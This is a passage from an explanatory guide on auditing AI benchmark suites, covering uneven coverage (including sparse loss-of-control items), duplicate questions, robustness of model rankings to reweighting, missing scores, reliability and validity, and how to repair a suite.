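The 0.4% figure for loss of control also overstates coverage. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment come from philosophy exams in MMLU and test knowledge of ethical theories, not whether a model behaves as its users intend. Only 31 questions cover the other components of loss of control, mostly power-seeking and self-reasoning.

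The zeros are plausible for these six benchmarks, which mainly test knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and bias. Gemini's labels for the missing capabilities are hard to verify, though, because the 597 questions whose labels experts checked probably included no examples of those capabilities.

The choice of benchmarks is a more important limit. *Bench-2-CoP* mainly used benchmarks that five large developers cite in public documents, and left out those for coding and mathematics. It also left out specialised evaluations, such as those by the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, arguing that confidential tests don't provide public accountability. The study is good evidence that popular general benchmarks can't support a claim about loss of control, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for it.

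In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) have since assembled a suite around the code's four risks. They selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and tested 18 models. They used word overlap to avoid duplicates and capped the number of items from each benchmark so that no single source would dominate.

Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is still uneven across the risks. Two AI judges both graded 12,039 of the models' responses, of which 6,605 concerned manipulation and only 550 loss of control. These counts suggest a large difference in coverage, though they are not shares of the items, because the judges didn't grade questions with fixed answers. The overall scores match a plain average of the four risk scores, so each risk has a quarter of the weight, even if it is poorly measured because it was tested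 less.

### When a benchmark is narrow on purpose

Many benchmarks were never meant to be broad, which is a reasonable objection to all these comparisons. *Bench-2-CoP* found that 92.7% of the questions in BBQ are about discriminatory bias, which is what BBQ is designed to measure. Adding cybersecurity questions would make it a worse measure of bias. *Bench-2-CoP* suggests that one way to cover the code is to use a set of specialised benchmarks. Such a suite can be well balanced even if every benchmark in it is narrow.

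The objection is right about individual benchmarks. The problem arises when a suite has no other benchmarks to fill the gaps, or when a claim is broader than the items. BBQ covers nine protected characteristics, mainly from a Western point of view. It provides 96.4% of the bias questions in the six benchmarks, so a general claim about bias based on them has the same limits.

Stating the intended scope may not be enough to prevent such claims. Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had explored their dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

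An auditor should start from the claim people use the score to support, list the capabilities that claim implies and the share of the suite each should have, and compare the suite with that list. It is best to write the list before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose one that favours a particular model.

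## Test whether the ranking of models depends on the faults

A suite can be far from its target and still rank two models correctly, because one of them may lead whatever the weights are. The auditor can check this with the existing results, except for capabilities that the suite doesn't test.

### When new weights can reverse an order

Suppose the items fall into k groups whose weights add up to 1, and model X leads model Y by dᵢ points on group i. X's overall lead is

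G = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ.

If X scores at least as high as Y on every group, no choice of weights can put Y ahead. Otherwise, giving all the weight to a group where Y leads puts Y ahead. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, proved this for weighted averages such as the original Human Development Index, which combined countries' scores for health, education and standard of living.

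Nobody would defend giving one group all the weight, so Foster and colleagues also measure how far the weights have to shift. Scale every weight down by a share ε, and give the freed weight to the group where Y's lead is largest, M points. X's lead becomes (1 − ε)G − εM, which reaches zero at

ε = G / (G + M).

In the invented suite of 100 items, X leads Y by 10 points on skill A but trails by 10 on B and 40 on C. With weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, X leads by one point overall, so shifting ε = 1/(1 + 40), or 2.4%, of the weight to C is enough for a tie. Y's lead of 13.3 points under equal weights is much harder to overturn, because a tie would require shifting 13.3/(13.3 + 10), or 57%, of the weight to A.

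The auditor can also vary one weight at a time. If A has weight a, and B and C keep their two-to-one ratio, X's lead is

10a − 10 × ⅔(1 − a) − 40 × ⅓(1 − a) = 30a − 20.

The ranking of the models reverses when A's weight falls below two thirds. A makes up 70% of the items, but only 53% when each repeated question counts once.

Removing the copies also changes the differences between the models' scores. X then has 20 of 34 items right on A and Y has 31, so X's 10-point lead becomes a 32-point deficit. Y now leads on all three skills, so no weighting of the skills can put X ahead.

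This guarantee depends on how the auditor draws the groups. If the four repeated questions were a group of their own, X would lead on it by 50 points, and giving that group enough weight would put X ahead again. If every item were its own group, Y would be guaranteed to stay ahead only if it solved every item that X solved. The auditor should therefore use the list of capabilities to fix the groups in advance.

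### Separate a change of average from random error

Adding more items would not undo a reversal caused by new weights. With a million items per skill and the same accuracies, X would still lead by one point at 70/20/10 weights and trail by 13.3 points at equal weights, because the two averages measure different things. Clustering, by contrast, adds random error to a given average. If we keep all ten variants of a question and widen the error bar, X's lead stays at one point, but counting the question only once changes the lead.

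The table shows the results of applying both corrections to the invented suite. The standard errors are calculated by treating the variants of each question as a cluster and assuming that the models disagree on as few items as their totals allow.

| Scoring | Lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 items | X by 1.0 | 13.6 |
| Equal weight per skill | Y by 13.3 | 8.5 |
| Each question counted once | Y by 26.6 | 6.2 |
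| Each question counted once, equal weight per skill | Y by 27.5 | 6.5 |
| All items except skill A | Y by 20.0 | 6.8 |
| All items except skill B | X by 3.8 | 16.9 |
| All items except skill C | X by 5.6 | 15.0 |

Wherever X leads, the standard error is more than twice the lead. Y's lead is statistically significant only when each question counts once. Under equal weights it isn't, because four repeated questions still account for most of the score on A.

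### The test, step by step

For a real suite, the auditor recalculates the ranking in four ways:

1. Count each cluster once.
2. Weight the capabilities by the target distribution.
3. Draw several thousand sets of weights at random.
4. Leave out each capability, or each benchmark, in turn.

For every pair of models, the auditor then reports the lead under the target weights, its clustered standard error, and the share of random weightings that reverse the order. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) uses a similar measure, the "pairwise winning index", which is the share of random weightings in which one option beats another. It treats the order as undecided when neither option wins often enough. The auditor can put an error bar on the share of reversals by resampling the clusters within each capability and repeating the calculation.

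How often a model leads depends heavily on the range of the random weights. X leads in exactly 10% of all possible weightings of the three skills. But if everyone agrees that A deserves between 60% and 80% of the weight, and that B and C should split the rest two to one, X leads over two thirds of that range. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) therefore lets the user specify which weights are acceptable, and defines the stability of a ranking as the share of those weights that reproduce it. A user who cares only about first place can instead measure how often the winner stays the same.

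Even the method of drawing weights affects the result. In an example from Chen and Jagadish, one job candidate scores 97 for aptitude and 95 for experience, and another scores 99 and 89. The first candidate leads when aptitude has less than 75% of the weight. If that weight is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the first candidate leads in 75% of draws. Chen and Jagadish instead draw evenly over directions in the space of weights, and the first candidate then leads in 80%. Neither figure is the probability that the first candidate is better, and both depend on how the weights were drawn, so a report should state the method.

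A thorough test varies other choices as well as the weights. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) describes a sensitivity analysis that varies the weights, the treatment of missing values, the method of averaging and the choice of variables.

Some rankings barely change when the metrics are combined differently. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how well models use tools on financial tasks, ranks 13 models by the plain average of nine metrics. A program calculates some of the metrics, and a language model judges the others. Giving the two kinds equal weight swapped the models in eighth and ninth place and changed nothing else. Ranking the models by the median of the nine metrics produced the same swap. By contrast, 23 models ranked first under at least one of the random weightings that *BenchScope* tried.

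### The physical-AI audit

Navasardyan and Davtyan started with 152 models and 51 benchmarks of physical and spatial understanding. They chose 12 benchmarks that cover varied tasks and often appear in recent reports, then kept the 51 models with scores on at least eight of them. Of the 612 model-benchmark pairs, 564 have a score. They took 405 scores from published sources and produced the other 159 by running the benchmarks themselves. They used the median where published scores conflicted, but didn't systematically check the published scores.

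They measured how predictable each benchmark was by estimating its scores from the other 11 with ridge regression, which is linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. They left out one model at a time, fitted the regression on the other models, and predicted the left-out model's score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Models with a score | Standard deviation (points) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
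| Where2Place | Pointing to free space or usable parts | 50 | 19.8 | 0.73 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | Pointing to a described location | 51 | 18.1 | 0.72 |
| ERQA | Reasoning and planning for robots | 49 | 8.5 | 0.71 |
| CV-Bench | Depth, counting and position | 49 | 6.1 | 0.61 |
| MindCube | Combining several views of a scene | 42 | 11.7 | 0.60 |
| SAT | Reasoning about movement | 49 | 11.7 | 0.47 |
| EmbSpatial | Spatial relations from a first-person view | 51 | 8.0 | 0.46 |
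| OmniSpatial | Broad spatial reasoning | 42 | 6.1 | 0.45 |
| VSI-Bench | Spatial reasoning over video | 51 | 12.8 | 0.42 |
| BLINK | Visual perception across images | 41 | 12.3 | 0.38 |
| RoboSpatial | Spatial reasoning for robots | 47 | 9.5 | 0.35 |
| RealWorldQA | Questions about real-world scenes | 42 | 9.0 | 0.32 |

A low R² can mean that a benchmark tests something distinct or that its scores are noisy, as Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge. A benchmark with a moderate R² can also rank models much as another benchmark does. EmbSpatial has a rank correlation of 0.88 with CV-Bench, the highest of any pair, but its R² is only 0.46. A linear correlation of 0.88 would give an R² of about 0.77 from CV-Bench alone. Unusual scores, or noise from the ten other predictors, may explain the difference.

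Navasardyan and Davtyan identified substitutes by rank correlation instead. Two pairs exceeded 0.8, EmbSpatial with CV-Bench and Where2Place with RefSpatial-Bench (0.86). When they removed the effect of general ability, as measured by nine other benchmarks, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.25, but these two pairs stayed near 0.8, so their correlation doesn't simply reflect general ability. The correlation between ERQA and MindCube fell only from 0.66 to 0.61. A looser cut-off would have merged them as well.

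Navasardyan and Davtyan then replaced each of the two pairs with the average of its two columns and ranked the models again. Of the 51 models, 22 moved by three or more places. In the largest reported moves, MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places and GPT-4o rose nine. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight places and Claude Sonnet 4 rose eight.

Merging reduces the weight of pointing from 2/12 to 1/10. A model that leads by 30 points on both pointing benchmarks gains five points from them in the original average and three in the new one. This is why models that are relatively weak at pointing rose.

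Some of the movement probably comes from how widely scores vary on each benchmark rather than from duplication. The ranking appears to be based on average raw scores, and the two pointing benchmarks have standard deviations of 18 to 20 points, compared with 6 to 13 for the rest, so they had more influence than their nominal weight from the start. Standardising every column before merging would separate the two effects.

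The audit also doesn't give error bars for the ranks. When models have similar scores, a change of a fraction of a point can move one of them three places. Readers therefore can't tell from the count of 22 which pairs of models changed order by more than chance.

### Missing scores can change the ranking too

Navasardyan and Davtyan don't say how their averages treat the 48 empty cells. They must have filled in some of these cells for the regressions, which use up to 51 models, because only 27 models have all 12 scores.

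If the averages skip empty cells, a missing score on a hard benchmark raises a model's average, and a missing score on an easy one lowers it. A model with exactly the average score on every benchmark would average 55.0 overall, but 56.1 without its MindCube score and 54.0 without its BLINK score. Nine models lack a MindCube score and ten lack a BLINK score. Of the four models with the largest reported moves in the ranking, only GPT-4o has scores on every benchmark.

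The same problem affects a second ranking in the audit, based on four selected benchmarks. For each pair of models, it counts how often each one scored higher on the benchmarks where both have scores. All of the top four models lack a score on one of the four benchmarks, so a weakness there couldn't lower their rank.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes three ways to handle missing scores. An analyst can leave out incomplete cases, fill each gap with one estimate, or fill it with several estimates to show the uncertainty. Most methods of filling gaps assume that whether a score is missing doesn't depend on the score itself. Developers who publish only their good results violate this assumption, and no statistical test can detect the violation. An auditor can at least rank the models with complete scores separately, then check whether the order of the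 others stays the same under several ways of filling the gaps.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) shows how missing scores interact with duplicate benchmarks. Lin and Lin collected published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, with about 90% of the cells empty. They then added four exact copies of one benchmark and ranked the models again, and repeated this for eight benchmarks. The copies contain no new evidence, so an ideal method would leave the ranking unchanged. This makes the test easier to interpret than merging two similar benchmarks, where nobody knows how the ranking should change.

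Averaging standardised scores moved models by a mean of 5.9 places. First putting the benchmarks on a common scale of ability, while still weighting them equally, reduced this to 1.9 places. Also giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced it to 0.6, although one model still moved 44 places.

That rule did slightly worse than equal weighting when only a quarter of the models scored on the original also had scores on the copies, with an average move of 0.76 places compared with 0.68. The rule divides one benchmark's weight among five listings, so a model scored only on the original gets a fifth of the intended weight on that benchmark. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it has scores on, which cut the average move to 0.15 places. An auditor who reweights a suite with missing scores should check each model's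 actual weights as well as the nominal ones.

### Capabilities that the suite doesn't test

Reweighting cannot reveal the effect of a capability that the suite does not test, because there are no results to weight. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) tries to put an upper bound on how large these hidden differences between models could be.

The paper's notion of coverage differs from the share of items on each capability. For a subset T of a suite's benchmarks, it is

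f(T) = tr(P_T Σ) / tr(Σ),

where Σ is the correlation matrix of the whole suite, P_T is the projection onto the space spanned by the columns for T, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. In words, it is the share of the suite's standardised variance that lies in directions the subset captures. In a suite of 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, seven benchmarks gave 90% coverage.

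The complete suite always has 100% coverage by this definition, even if it leaves out a crucial skill. A subset with high coverage also doesn't necessarily rank models as the full suite does. Across 200 random subsets of six benchmarks, Wang found a correlation of only 0.09 between coverage and how well a subset reproduced the full ranking.

The bound on hidden differences comes from geometry. Wang represents capabilities as a convex shape, one without dents, in a space of many dimensions. Each benchmark measures the width of the shape from one direction. Two shapes can have the same width in every measured direction and still differ in between. The largest such difference is at most

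e + C × R × m^(−1/(d − 1)).

In this bound, m is the number of benchmarks, d is their effective number of dimensions (the participation ratio), and R is the distance from the average model to the most extreme one. The term e allows for small mismatches in the measurements, and C is a factor that depends mainly on d. If d is 5, halving the second term takes about 16 times as many benchmarks, because 2⁴ = 16. The bound applies only to directions within the space the suite measures. For differences entirely outside that space, the paper's only limit is 2R, the full width of the space it allows for capabilities.

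For the stronger half of the models on the 12-benchmark suite (148 in all), Wang estimated the bound at 27.6 standard deviations, about 385 times the gap between the top two models. Wang therefore calls the ranking structurally indeterminate.

The estimate doesn't support that conclusion. R is 7.30 for these models, so the paper's trivial limit of 2R is 14.6. A bound of 27.6 exceeds that limit, so it rules nothing out. The estimates for the paper's other two leaderboards also exceed their trivial limits, at 21.2 against 10.1 and 16.1 against 8.6. The formula also includes an angle that, as defined, can't exceed 1.57 radians, but the three reported values range from 1.88 to 2.10. Applied consistently, the paper's rule would make every pair of models indistinguishable, including the best and the worst.

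Wang warns that the bounds are worst-case and that benchmarks may distinguish real models better than the bounds suggest. Wang also cautions that relying too heavily on the bounds could lead people to abandon benchmark rankings prematurely. Even a correct bound would give the largest possible difference between two models, not the likely difference.

In a more informative experiment from the same paper, Wang randomly split the 12 benchmarks into six visible and six hidden ones, 500 times. The top model changed in 92% of the trials, and on average 2.8 of the top five changed. Six benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to which of these models ranks first. But the top two were only 0.07 standard deviations apart on the full suite, so ordinary noise could also easily swap them. The hidden benchmarks were also limited to existing tests, and results on a capability that nobody tests might agree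 with the visible results more or less closely than the hidden ones did.

For a particular missing capability, the algebra of reweighting gives a more useful answer. If the capability deserves a share u of the total weight, and Y leads by G points on everything else, X can overtake only if its lead on the missing capability is greater than

G × (1 − u) / u.

With both corrections, Y leads by 27.5 points in the invented suite. If a missing skill D deserves a quarter of the weight, X would have to lead on D by more than 82.5 points to overtake Y. If Y led by only one point, X would need a lead of just over three points on D. The auditor can't measure X's lead on D without writing items for it, but can state how large it would have to be and let readers judge whether that is plausible.

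## Judge what the statistics say about validity

Few duplicates and balanced coverage don't guarantee that a suite supports the claim people make with its scores.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test. A construct is the trait or skill that the score is taken to measure, and Messick describes two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct consistently raises or lowers scores, as when difficult wording makes a physics exam partly a test of reading.

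Uneven coverage is a form of underrepresentation. Duplicates can add to it, and they also create irrelevant variance by repeating the quirks of a single question, such as an ambiguous word or a wrong answer key.

Whether an influence on scores is irrelevant depends on what the test is claimed to measure, so no calculation on the score matrix can determine it. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power".

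### Copies make a test look more reliable

Reliability is the degree to which an equivalent test would give the same results. The most common measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for k items with a mean correlation of r̄,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄).

Ten items with a mean correlation of 0.1 have an alpha of 1/1.9 = 0.53. Suppose each item appears twice, and every model gives the same result on both copies. The 20 items form 190 pairs, of which 10 correlate at 1 and 180 at 0.1. The mean correlation rises to 28/190 = 0.147, and alpha rises to 0.78.

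The copies add no information, since every model's percentage score stays the same. Ten new questions with the same mean correlation of 0.1 would have raised alpha only to 0.69, so copying questions raises alpha more than writing new ones. With ten copies of each item, alpha would reach 0.96. *Does item homogeneity indicate internal consistency or item redundancy in psychometric scales?* (Boyle, 1991) warns that high internal consistency in a questionnaire may only mean that its questions are rewordings of one another.

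An auditor can correct for copied questions by keeping the copies together when splitting the items to estimate reliability. Cortina (1993) lists, among the commonly accepted statements about alpha, that it is the mean of all split-half reliabilities. To calculate a split-half reliability, the auditor divides the items into two halves, correlates the models' scores on them, and converts the correlation r into 2r/(1 + r) because each half is shorter than the full test. A random split of the 20 items separates the copies of about half the duplicated questions, so the halves correlate partly because they contain the same questions. With both copies of each question in the same half, the correlation is 0.36 and the reliability returns to 0.53.

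### Copies can look like a separate skill

Factor analysis looks for groups of items whose results rise and fall together, and treats each group as a sign of an underlying trait, or factor. Some of the variation in each item's results is specific to that item. But if a test includes ten versions of the item, all ten share that variation, and the analysis finds a factor. The psychologist Raymond Cattell called such factors "bloated specifics".

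*Self-pathology, the five-factor model, and bloated specific factors* (2016) demonstrates the effect with 1,553 participants. When the researchers included all 15 closely related scales about problems with the sense of self, the scales formed their own factor, separate from the broad trait of neuroticism. When they included only some, the scales grouped with neuroticism. The result also held for measures of social withdrawal, but only partly for anxiousness. *Maladaptive Variants of Adaptive Traits and Bloated Specific Factors* reports the same effect in 23 of 25 sets of analyses.

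An auditor who finds a factor in models' results that looks like a skill can repeat the analysis with one item from each cluster of redundant items. If the factor disappears, it depended on the copies. The skill may still be real, because one or two remaining items can't form a factor even if they measure a real skill. To tell whether it is real, the auditor needs several items that test the skill but differ in source and wording.

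### A distinct benchmark may only be a noisy one

Shi and colleagues chose the least correlated benchmark first. This method can select a benchmark whose scores are just noise, because randomly assigned scores would not correlate with those of any other benchmark.

Noise lowers correlations by a predictable amount. If two benchmarks have reliabilities r_xx and r_yy, the correlation between their true scores is approximately

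r_true = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy),

where r_xy is the correlation between the measured scores. Suppose that two benchmarks test exactly the same skill, that models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that each model has about a 50% chance on each item. A benchmark with 1,000 independent items then has a reliability of 0.91, and one with 30 has a reliability of 0.23. Their measured scores would correlate at only √(0.91 × 0.23) = 0.46. *BenchScope*'s rule of adding a benchmark if it correlates below 0.7 with the others would admit the small one as new, although it adds nothing but noise.

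The reliability in this formula should come from split halves, with clusters kept whole. Repeat runs are also useful, but they measure only how much a model's answers vary between attempts. If a benchmark's answer key is full of random mistakes, a model that always gives the same answers will still get the same score every time. Reliability estimated from repeat runs would then be perfect, even though models' scores on the two halves of the benchmark would barely correlate.

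A correlation that stays low after the correction is evidence of a distinct signal, but the correction also magnifies sampling error. With 50 models, a measured correlation of 0.46 has a standard error of about 0.11. If the correction divides by 0.46, the standard error rises to about 0.25, before allowing for errors in the two reliabilities. An auditor often can't tell whether a 30-item benchmark is distinct, and should report that uncertainty instead of calling the benchmark unique.

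### A reliable signal can come from the wrong source

Consistent scores can still reflect a benchmark's format more than its subject. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight because of saturation or formatting problems. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, then checked whether benchmarks with the same label rank models alike and those with different labels rank them differently.

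Capability benchmarks passed the first test but mostly failed the second. For example, model rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed about as well across the two labels as within them. Safety benchmarks often failed the first test, as correlations among benchmarks of bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content were frequently near or below zero.

The capability labels may have failed only because the analysis doesn't remove the effect of general ability. The low correlations among safety benchmarks are also ambiguous. Desai and colleagues stress that a concept such as bias may have several parts that needn't be correlated, so two valid benchmarks of it could give different results.

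Shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than shared concept did, but the size of the effect depended on how Desai and colleagues classified formats. In their regression on pairs of benchmarks, with three score formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by an AI judge and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero.

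Their most useful result for a coverage audit concerns BBQ, the bias benchmark that supplied 96.4% of the bias questions in *Bench-2-CoP*. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

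General ability could explain part of that difference, since it affects most accuracy scores. But the result is more convincing because Desai and colleagues took the hypothesis from earlier work instead of searching their own data for it. They found a similar gap, 0.14, for a fairness benchmark that seems to track knowledge, but they chose that hypothesis after seeing the correlations. A suite that relies on BBQ accuracy can meet its target share of bias items while providing very little evidence about bias.

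### Shortcuts can empty a well-filled cell

Messick uses the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for clues that let people answer correctly without the skill being tested. Suppose a suite has 100 items on a skill, and 60 of them contain such a clue. Model P doesn't use the clues and can solve half of the items, so it scores 50%. Model Q can solve only a fifth of the items without the clues, but it uses them and scores 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 68%. The coverage table shows 100 items on the skill, but only 40 of them test it for Q.

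To look for shortcuts, an auditor can remove the part of the item that the skill requires, such as the video or the passage, and see whether models still answer correctly. One correct answer is weak evidence, because a model guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. Three models guessing independently are all right only 1.6% of the time. Song and colleagues applied the same idea when they ran simple programs on video benchmarks. Such tests find only the shortcuts that the auditor thinks to test for.

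Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest treating an item as suspect if success on it is weakly related, unrelated or negatively related to success on the rest of the benchmark. This check doesn't require guessing what the shortcut is. They list formatting quirks, odd answer keys and leaked questions as possible sources of irrelevant variance.

This check can mislead when a suite has both redundancy and gaps. The only item on a rare skill may correlate weakly with the rest because the rest tests other things, while an item with many copies will have a high correlation because the rest includes those copies. In the example of ten items, copying each one raises the correlation between an item and the rest of the test from 0.22 to 0.34. The auditor should therefore leave out an item's own cluster when calculating its correlation with the rest, and read the flagged items before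 removing any.

### Benchmark² and the value of agreement

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, score the quality of benchmarks directly. They tested 11 models from four families on 15 benchmarks and combined three measures:

- Ranking consistency is the average Kendall correlation between a benchmark's ranking of the models and the rankings from other benchmarks in its field. Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.
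- Discriminability is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, times the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than two points.
- Capability alignment is exp(−12v), where v is how often a smaller model passes an item that a larger model from the same family fails.

After rescaling consistency to run from 0 to 1, the overall score gives it a weight of 0.3, discriminability 0.3 and alignment 0.4.

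Benchmarks score higher on the consistency measure when they overlap, but an overlap audit counts the same overlap as redundancy. AIME 2024 has the lowest consistency of the 15 benchmarks, at 0.52. Adding an exact copy of it to the four other mathematics benchmarks would raise its consistency to (4 × 0.52 + 1)/5 = 0.62.

The two views are compatible because the value of agreement depends on its source. When benchmarks with different sources and formats rank models alike, that is some evidence that they measure the same thing, but agreement between copies is not. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks is circular, and they offer the other two measures as a partial remedy.

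However, those two measures don't reliably detect noise. The last column shows the approximate scores that the formulas in *Benchmark²* would give a 30-question benchmark on which every model, whatever its ability, has a 3% chance of passing each question.

| Measure | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | 30 questions scored at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking consistency | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Discriminability | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
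| Capability alignment | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Overall quality | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The random benchmark would rank above 12 of the 15 real ones. Dividing by a very low mean inflates its discriminability, and each item is worth 3.3 points, so any difference between two models exceeds the two-point threshold. Its alignment is high because small models rarely pass any items, so they have few chances to outscore larger ones.

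AIME 2024 scores range from 0 to 53%, far more than chance would produce, so they aren't just noise. But the benchmark ranks first partly because it is hard and short, and the overall score doesn't show whether its low consistency comes from testing a distinct skill or from having few items.

Qian and colleagues also used discriminability and alignment to select about 35% of the items. Model rankings from the selected items had a correlation of 0.93 with those from the full benchmarks, but random selection gave 0.91. Rankings from repeated samples of the selected items were more stable, at 0.69 compared with 0.59. Some of that gain comes from the selection method, which makes items on which larger models beat smaller ones more likely to be chosen.

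### What benchmark developers report

Bean and colleagues found that few developers collect the evidence needed to settle such questions. In their review of 445 benchmarks, 17.1% chose at least some items at random from a defined set of possible tasks. More often, developers deliberately picked items to represent parts of the task (55.2%) or filtered a larger collection by fixed rules (46.2%). Both methods can give good coverage, but the results depend on what the developers think matters.

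A benchmark category can contain many items and still be unrepresentative. For example, Bean and colleagues note that contests such as AIME forbid calculators, so problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from these contests may have plenty of mathematics items, but it doesn't test how well models handle large numbers.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Some evidence of validity was given for 53.4%, though this could be as little as an argument that the design reflects what users want. Developers compared their benchmark with other benchmarks for 35.2% and with a more realistic setting for 31.2%.

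These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers papers from leading conferences, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies release themselves.

### Check scores against an outcome outside the suite

None of these statistics shows whether a higher score predicts better results in use. Testing that requires comparing scores with an outcome measured outside the suite, such as the share of a model's code changes that maintainers accept or the share of customer problems it resolves without help.

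Even recent attempts to rate benchmarks leave out predictive validity. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement remains, and how many capable models have reported scores on them. A benchmark could do well on all three even if its scores didn't predict performance on anything else.

Reliability is a poor substitute, because it can rise while prediction gets worse. If each of k items correlates at v with the outcome and the items correlate at r̄ with one another, the total score correlates with the outcome at

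kv / √(k + k(k − 1) r̄).

The table uses v = 0.2.

| Test | Alpha | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ten varied items (r̄ = 0.1) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| The same ten, each copied once | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Ten similar items (r̄ = 0.5) | 0.91 | 0.27 |

The varied items predict better because each captures a different part of the outcome. Human questionnaires can show the same pattern. A presentation from the Personality Project gives examples from research on gender, environmental attitudes and beliefs about gun control in which less internally consistent scales were more valid. It is an open question whether AI benchmarks behave this way.

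For a suite, the auditor can measure the same outcome for every model and compare how well the original and corrected scores predict it. If counting each cluster once and reweighting the skills improves the prediction, that supports the corrections much more strongly than a lower redundancy figure does. The auditor should choose the corrections before looking at the outcome, or test them on models that were not used to choose them.

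The main obstacle to correlating scores with outcomes is the small number of models. With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. People also tend to deploy only models with good scores, and this narrower range of scores makes any relationship harder to see. A correlation may even be weak because the outcome is a poor measure of quality. For example, maintainers might accept code because it is short rather than because it is correct. Messick accepts that testers sometimes have to do without studies of this relationship, when samples are too small or outcomes too unreliable, but they then need a stronger argument from other evidence that the score means what they claim.

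## Repair the suite by reweighting, removing or adding items

An audit can find several faults in one suite, and no single repair fixes them all. Reweighting can't add coverage of a skill that no item tests, and ten copies of an item still count ten times after new items are written.

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| Exact copies | Delete all but one |
| Near-duplicates | Make each cluster share the weight of one question |
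| A skill has the wrong share but enough items to measure it | Reweight to the target distribution |
| A skill has very few items, or none | Write new items |
| The suite has more items than the comparison needs | Remove items at random within each skill |
| Two benchmarks rank models alike | Make them share one weight, and keep both if the budget allows |

One formula covers the repairs that change weights. If skill i has a target share qᵢ and its items form Cᵢ clusters, each item in a cluster of m gets the weight

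w = qᵢ / (Cᵢ × m).

In the invented suite with equal target shares, each of the ten variants of a repeated question gets about 0.1% of the total weight. An unrepeated item on skill A gets 1%, and an item on skill C gets 3.3%.

### Delete copies or share their weight

Deleting all but one item in a cluster gives the cluster the same total weight as keeping all m items at 1/m each, but the two scores differ in precision. If σ² is the variance of one result and ρ is the intraclass correlation, a single surviving item contributes a variance of σ², while the average of all m contributes

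σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m.

Averaging ten variants reduces the variance from σ² for a single variant to 0.77σ² if the correlation between variants, ρ, is 0.74, which is Qiu's estimate for GSM-Symbolic. If ρ is 0.2, the variance falls to 0.28σ². Keeping the extra variants therefore reduces the variance unless ρ is 1, as it is for exact copies.

Sharing weight is also safer than deletion when a similarity rule wrongly joins two different questions, because it only halves the weight of each and the auditor can undo it later. The main argument for deletion is that it saves running time, since an agent task can take hours. An auditor who deletes should choose at random which variant to keep, because keeping the one that best separates the models would favour some of them.

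Weighting each item by 1/m, where m is the number of items in its cluster, does not always give the most precise overall score. If cluster size is unrelated to difficulty, item weights proportional to 1/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] minimise the score's variance, where ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. These weights are equal when ρ is 0 and proportional to 1/m when ρ is 1.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR uses a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and the 1/m rule. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR's fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks each. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), each task in a family of m gets a weight of 1/√m when METR fits the curve. A family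 of 20 therefore has about 4.5 times the total weight of a lone task, compared with 20 times under equal weighting and the same weight under the 1/m rule.

By the formula above, a weight of 1/√m gives the most precise estimate when ρ = 1/(1 + √m), which is 0.33 for a family of four and 0.18 for a family of 20. METR publishes its raw data, so others could check whether ρ in its families is close to these values.

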